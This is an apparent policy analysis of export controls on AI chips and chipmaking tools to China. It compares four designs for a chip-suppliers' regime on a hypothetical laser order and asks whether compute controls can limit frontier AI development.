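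Published estimates of Huawei's AI chip output vary widely, partly because they count different things. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while some industry analysts expected several times as many. Huawei had obtained more than two million processor chips from TSMC through an intermediary, and TechInsights found TSMC processors and South Korean memory in some Huawei 910Cs it opened in 2025. Huawei's sales in those years are therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories could make. Once the imported stock runs out, high-bandwidth memory may limit production more than processors do.

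Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours strict controls, estimated that Huawei's AI chips would provide 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, and forecast 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The forecast percentage falls because Nvidia's output grows faster than Huawei's. The forecast depends heavily on yield and memory supply, but Huawei would have to exceed it many times over to catch up with Nvidia.

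### Chinese toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly from a small base. The five largest listed ones (NAURA, AMEC, ACM Research, Piotech and Hwatsing) had revenue of about $7.2 billion in 2024, equal to roughly 15 per cent of what China spent on tools that year. That total includes some revenue from NAURA's other products and leaves out smaller and unlisted companies such as Huawei's partner SiCarrier. A widely quoted Chinese estimate puts domestic toolmakers' share at 35 per cent in 2025, and at more than 40 per cent in etching and deposition. The estimate is hard to check because it depends on what counts as a tool and whether the share is measured by number of machines or by spending.

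Chinese companies' progress varies greatly by type of tool. They do well in etching, cleaning and photoresist removal, and increasingly in deposition, but they remain weak in inspection and have almost no share in lithography. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese etching and deposition tools may process fewer wafers an hour, and that their makers would struggle to replace all of Tokyo Electron's machines quickly.

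China has worked on lithography for a long time. Shanghai Micro Electronics, founded in 2002, sells machines for older chips, but its long-promised immersion machine has not reached mass production. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, SMIC was testing another Chinese immersion machine, but that machine was designed for 28 nm chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

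### Do controls speed up substitution?

Many opponents of the controls say the restrictions have given China the chipmaking tool industry it could not build by itself. Export refusals have pushed Chinese chipmakers towards local tools, and so has the government. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese companies.

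NAURA's revenue did not grow faster after the October 2022 controls, as one would expect it to have done if the controls had caused this growth. It grew by about 60 per cent in 2021, 52 per cent in 2022, 50 per cent in 2023 and 35 per cent in 2024. It had also grown by about 50 per cent in 2018, before the United States restricted Huawei or SMIC. This isn't a clean test, because a company finds it harder to keep growing at the same rate as it gets larger, and Chinese chipmakers may have started preparing for broader controls as early as 2019.

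Comparing tools gives stronger evidence. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, longer than it has been denied almost any other tool, and lithography is where its companies are furthest behind. Those companies did best in etching, where AMEC had caught up enough by 2015 for the United States to lift a control. How hard a tool is to build seems to affect their progress much more than whether China can import it.

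China also wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Its leaders would hardly have abandoned that policy if the United States had kept selling. The controls probably changed the chipmakers' behaviour more than the government's.

The substitution argument is therefore fairly convincing for etching and deposition tools, which Chinese companies could nearly match anyway. Refusing to export these tools gives Chinese toolmakers orders and experience, and does little harm to the Chinese factory that wanted them. The argument is weak for lithography, where the factory has no alternative supplier. Even ChinaTalk, which says the MATCH Act could speed up the use of Chinese tools, considers the general argument weak.

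### How long a refusal lasts

A working prototype and useful production can be decades apart, so the table keeps them separate.

| Buyer and item | Refusal | First working version | Useful production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, centrifuges | 1975 | 1982 | 2006 |
| Iraq, enrichment | After 1981 | Small amounts by 1990 | None before the 1991 war |
| China, EUV machines | 2019 | Prototype in 2025, without chips | Forecast for 2028 to 2030 |
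| China, advanced immersion machines | 2023–2024 | Less advanced machine on trial in 2025 | No reliable forecast |
| China, AI accelerators | 2022 | Huawei already had its own designs | Far below Nvidia's output in 2025 |

Judging from these few cases, refusing to sell a country a machine that is hard to make delays it by roughly ten years, while refusing to sell it finished chips delays it much less. Huawei could already design accelerators when the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best ones to China, so the chip controls mainly limit how many accelerators China has. That limit depends on the controls on chipmaking tools keeping Huawei's production low.

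Nuclear suppliers could hope the buyer would change its mind during the delay, as Brazil did. Inspectors could then confirm the change and suppliers could start selling. The United States is using the delay to Chinese chipmaking to stay ahead. In 2023 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said America was a couple of years ahead of China and would not let it catch up. American companies have since built huge data centres and TSMC has opened a factory in Arizona, while China has funded toolmakers and learned to train good models on fewer chips. Neither government has used the time to negotiate terms on which sales could resume.

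The value of the delay also depends on how good the buyer's own version has to be. A centrifuge from the 1960s can still enrich uranium for a bomb, so once a country has built enough of them, Urenco's better ones no longer matter. If a Chinese EUV machine made its first chips in 2030, they would compete with chips made on newer ASML models, which have been reaching customers since late 2023. China would still be behind, but with enough electricity and factories it could make up some of the difference by using more chips.

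## Designs for a chip suppliers' regime, tested on one export request

A refusal delays a buyer only until another supplier fills the order. Governments that want to prevent this could organise chip exporters in at least four ways, which differ most in what they offer China.

| | Expanded Wassenaar list | Toolmakers' group | Conditional-sales group | Pact with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 42 states, including Russia | United States, Netherlands, Japan, perhaps Germany and South Korea | The same five, plus Taiwan | United States, China and as many others as possible |
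| List | Tools and parts that every member agrees to add | Tools and parts that China can't make well | AI chips, memory, tools and parts | AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| Terms of sale | Each government sets its own | Denial to advanced Chinese factories | Sale to buyers that accept inspection | Sale to members under monitoring, denial to outsiders |
| Decisions | Consensus on the list | Consensus on the list, consultation on sales | Published criteria, which each government applies | Agreement between Washington and Beijing |
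| Enforcement | None | Loss of American parts | No further deliveries | Inspections, sanctions and finally sabotage |

### Where the designs come from

Expanding the Wassenaar list is closest to what governments already do. Allen and Goldston describe an informal practice called "Wassenaar minus one", in which like-minded members adopt matching national controls on items the full group has not listed. This gets around Russia's veto but leaves the official list unchanged.

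Khan's 2021 forum is an early version of the toolmakers' group, although it would also include Taiwan and South Korea. Chen and Tozzi want the United States to rally its partners for the same purpose, and the MATCH Act would impose much of what such a group would agree on without creating one. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is closest to a conditional-sales group, but its condition concerns how the buyer's government regulates AI. The version in the table places the condition on the buyer itself, as the nuclear exporters' project safeguards did.

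Three proposals from 2025 would include China, or at least seek common ground with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, and cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent. It targets "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, which the United States and China both have reason to fear. A seller would need a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there.

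Hendrycks and his co-authors think Washington and Beijing will hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They don't expect a treaty to restrain either power. Their example of smuggling, in which a company in Singapore illegally sends chips on to China, also fits awkwardly with a common front.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop dangerously large training runs. It combines limits built into the chips, a registry of who holds them, export controls and production quotas. The paper takes the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement as models, and doesn't assume that the political will exists.

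The strictest of the three is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI computing. Some leading models of 2025 used more than that. Members would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approved. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could enter.

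### An order for a laser

Suppose a factory in Shanghai bought an immersion DUV machine from ASML before the Dutch controls began. The laser that produces the machine's light is now wearing out. ASML applies for a licence to send a replacement, and the Dutch government refuses because it suspects the factory makes processors for Huawei's accelerators. The factory then orders a compatible laser from a Japanese manufacturer. The laser is on the Dutch control list but not the Japanese one.

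Under present arrangements, Japanese officials would probably never see this order, and the machine could be running again within weeks. The manufacturer needs no licence to sell an unlisted laser to a commercial chip factory, and no published rule requires the Dutch to tell Japan that they refused.

### The order under Wassenaar rules

Wassenaar members would first have to agree to list the laser. Allen and Goldston say that adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances, and Russia would probably object.

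If the members did list it, the Japanese manufacturer would need a licence, so officials in Tokyo would at least look at the order. They might not know about the Dutch refusal, because Wassenaar's reports would probably leave out the factory's name or arrive too late.

The Japanese trade ministry would decide alone, using its own criteria. Wassenaar's founding document rules out action against any particular state or group of states, so the members could not adopt a common policy on Chinese chip factories. They could agree on exactly which lasers need a licence and still disagree about whether any given customer should get one.

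### The order in a toolmakers' group

A toolmakers' group could adopt the NSG's no-undercut rule. After refusing the export, the Dutch would notify Tokyo and Washington, naming the factory, the laser and the reason. Japanese officials would have to call The Hague before approving the sale, and would hear about the suspected link to Huawei. The test would be whether the factory makes advanced chips, however ordinary the laser is.

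Japan could still approve the sale. Allen and Goldston cite a July 2023 Reuters report that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial to its new controls, so the two governments might agree on the facts but reach different decisions. The United States could then threaten to stop supplying the laser maker with American components, or to withdraw Japan's exemption from the foreign direct product rule. The NSG has never had such a penalty, though Japan would reasonably question whether a regime enforced mainly by one member was really a collective one.

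The company might also get around a refusal. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for some chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, Japanese companies responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because Japan has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. A laser maker with a plant outside the group could do the same.

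The group would have no control over RSLaser, the Beijing company that might be able to supply a substitute. A refusal might reduce the factory's output but would give RSLaser a customer, and the members could well disagree about whether refusing was worthwhile. ASML has already lost the order and would want Japan to refuse, while the Japanese company would rather have the sale.

### The order when sales depend on inspection

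In a conditional-sales group, the Netherlands would refuse the request but offer to let the factory have the laser if it allowed inspectors to confirm that it made no processors for AI accelerators above an agreed performance level. Japan would apply the same condition, so the factory would gain nothing by asking Japan instead.

The factory could at least try to overturn a refusal by accepting the condition, an option it would not have under Wassenaar or a toolmakers' group. It might accept if it made chips for cars, but it would not if it made Huawei's processors, and the condition would then work as an embargo.

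Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of telling the two apart. The draft superintelligence agreement notes that current AI chips are recognisable by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. A chip factory usually makes the processor and another plant attaches the memory later, so inspectors at the factory would have to examine the circuit layout, which the factory's customers regard as a trade secret. They could use cameras and seals to detect undeclared production, as the IAEA does in nuclear plants, where it has more than 1,400 cameras.

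The supplier would also keep some leverage after the sale, because the new laser will wear out too. If the factory expelled the inspectors, it would get no replacement.

This design fails because no such inspectors exist, and if they did, the Chinese government would have to let them in. It might refuse even for a factory that had nothing to hide, to avoid setting a precedent. An inspection that found no violations still might not satisfy the United States.

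### The order under a pact with China

The result depends on which pact the two governments sign. A pact aimed only at terrorists and pariah states would not cover the Shanghai factory, so nobody would have to tell Japan about the Dutch refusal, and Japan would have no reason under the pact to stop the sale. Under a global production quota like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, officials would presumably ask whether the repaired machine would take China over its limit.

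The draft superintelligence agreement has more detailed rules, but they don't make clear how to treat the laser. The draft restricts sales of equipment for making AI chips, even between members, but not equipment for making other advanced chips. An immersion machine can make both, and the draft leaves the full equipment list to an annex, so the first dispute would be over which rule applied.

Under the stricter design, a technical body would track the sale, but approval would require the agreement of an executive council on which only the United States and China would initially sit. The two countries would have to consider whether the laser might be diverted, and whether China might leave the agreement and use the factory to build up its AI. China would presumably vote for its own factory, so the United States would decide. The Netherlands and Japan would have no vote, so the Dutch refusal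 would have no formal weight.

China could also use the council's veto. Any transfer of such equipment between or even within member countries needs the council's consent, so China could block an EUV machine on its way to TSMC's plant in Arizona. The American and Chinese governments would probably trade approvals, such as a laser for Shanghai in exchange for a machine for Arizona. That arrangement might be stable, but Congress is unlikely to accept a Chinese veto over American chip factories while it is debating how to tighten controls on Chinese ones.

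### What the designs still need

Gaps in legal authority are the easiest to close. Dutch and Japanese law covers services and named buyers less broadly than American law does. Allen and Goldston note that the EU has no list of restricted buyers, so it has to use sanctions instead.

However, both allies can control more goods under existing law. Japan based its 2023 controls on a 1949 trade law and could add the laser in the same way. Allen and Goldston conclude that a lack of legal powers can't fully explain the allies' slowness.

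Compensation would be affordable for one laser but expensive for a whole industry. Tokyo Electron had sales of about ¥2.43 trillion in the year to March 2025, 42 per cent of them in China, and a gross margin of about 47 per cent. If it lost all of its Chinese sales, the cost would be roughly:

¥2.43 trillion × 0.42 × 0.47 ≈ ¥480 billion a year, or about $3 billion

This is an upper limit, because a toolmakers' group would restrict only some of those sales. The members would still have to agree on who would pay, and companies would have an incentive to claim orders they would never have won. The draft superintelligence agreement raises the issue of compensating American chip owners. The Fifth Amendment would require the US government to pay them if it seized their chips, but it would not help a Japanese toolmaker.

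An inspectorate would take years to build, and longer if it depended on new technology. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI chips and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, chips that reliably count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread enough. If work started in January 2027, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

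Inspectors could start with simpler methods. Ansari says cloud companies' billing records are usable now, and reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But if one large job in a hundred were forbidden, and the software made mistakes 5 per cent of the time in each direction, it would flag about five lawful jobs for every forbidden one. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. The laser request would need none of this technology, only trained people with access to the factory, but that access is the hardest thing to get China to accept.

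The pact with China needs a shared fear, which legislation can't create. The United States and the Soviet Union shared one in 1974, and the London guidelines did not restrict their own weapons. A pact against rogue actors would similarly let Washington and Beijing keep their AI projects while denying chips to third parties.

The draft superintelligence agreement would require much more, since both governments would have to halt their own most advanced AI work. A comparable nuclear agreement would have required the superpowers to stop developing their own weapons. The draft acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept such a halt. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt could work, because armed forces want the capabilities that would be most dangerous.

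American AI companies have since become more worried. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on behalf of Anthropic that companies must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. But these are competing companies in one country, so their agreement is little evidence of what the Chinese government fears.

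### Does control of chips control frontier AI?

All four designs assume that a country without enough chips can't build the most capable AI. Hendrycks and colleagues defend this assumption by calling computing power the dominant factor in AI performance. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used on a model and its benchmark results, and steady improvement across fifteen orders of magnitude.

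That correlation can't show how much of the improvement came from computing power. Developers improved their algorithms in the same years that they bought more chips, so models that used more computing power usually had better algorithms too.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a different account in December 2026. He wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, according to a Chinese report on his statement, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan thought a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run.

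It is possible to work out how many chips such a run needs. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it reaches 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, it does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

Huawei's 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's total processing performance, so China would need some 42,000 of them, about a fifth of the 200,000 AI chips that the head of BIS thought Huawei could make in 2025. Huawei's chips would probably run less efficiently in large groups, and China would also need Anthropic's algorithms. Even so, the controls are far too loose to stop China from doing one training run of this size.

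The strongest models may need more compute. In a discussion of the announcement under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" models could exclude the largest ones, and guessed that training Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would triple the number of chips needed, which would still be within China's reach.

But Kaplan also wrote that computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Besides the final training run, a company uses it to test ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Chip controls can therefore slow a country's research even if the country has enough chips to train any one model.

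Some algorithms also work better with more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that saves about 10 per cent of the computing power in a small training run but 75 per cent in a run 100,000 times as large. A laboratory with few chips would gain little from such a technique and might never notice its value. Davidson thinks this effect would do little to slow AI companies that are automating their own research, but those companies already have plenty of chips.

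*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that limiting research on new capabilities to 15 per cent of AI companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by about a year. The estimate assumes that researchers can't easily do without chips, so Kaplan's description of how a leading laboratory works is better evidence of this.

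Chip controls are better at keeping a rival behind than at keeping a particular capability out of reach. The draft superintelligence agreement cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. If one country has twenty times as much computing power as another, then at that rate the second could match the first's present models in about 2.7 years (3^2.7 ≈ 20), but the first would have better models by then. A toolmakers' group that wanted to preserve a lead would still get some benefit in return for its lost sales.

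A pact to keep terrorists from training dangerous models would stop working as training came to need fewer chips, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if better models exist elsewhere. If the number of chips needed keeps falling threefold each year, a model that takes 32,000 H100s today would take fewer than 16 in seven years (32,000 ÷ 3⁷ ≈ 15), and the draft agreement would let anyone own that many without inspection. Controls on uranium are much more dependable, because better designs have reduced the amount a bomb needs only a few-fold since 1945.

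In response, the draft agreement would ban much of the research that makes training cheaper. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on the rest. A group of exporters that licenses lasers and chips has no means of doing any of this.
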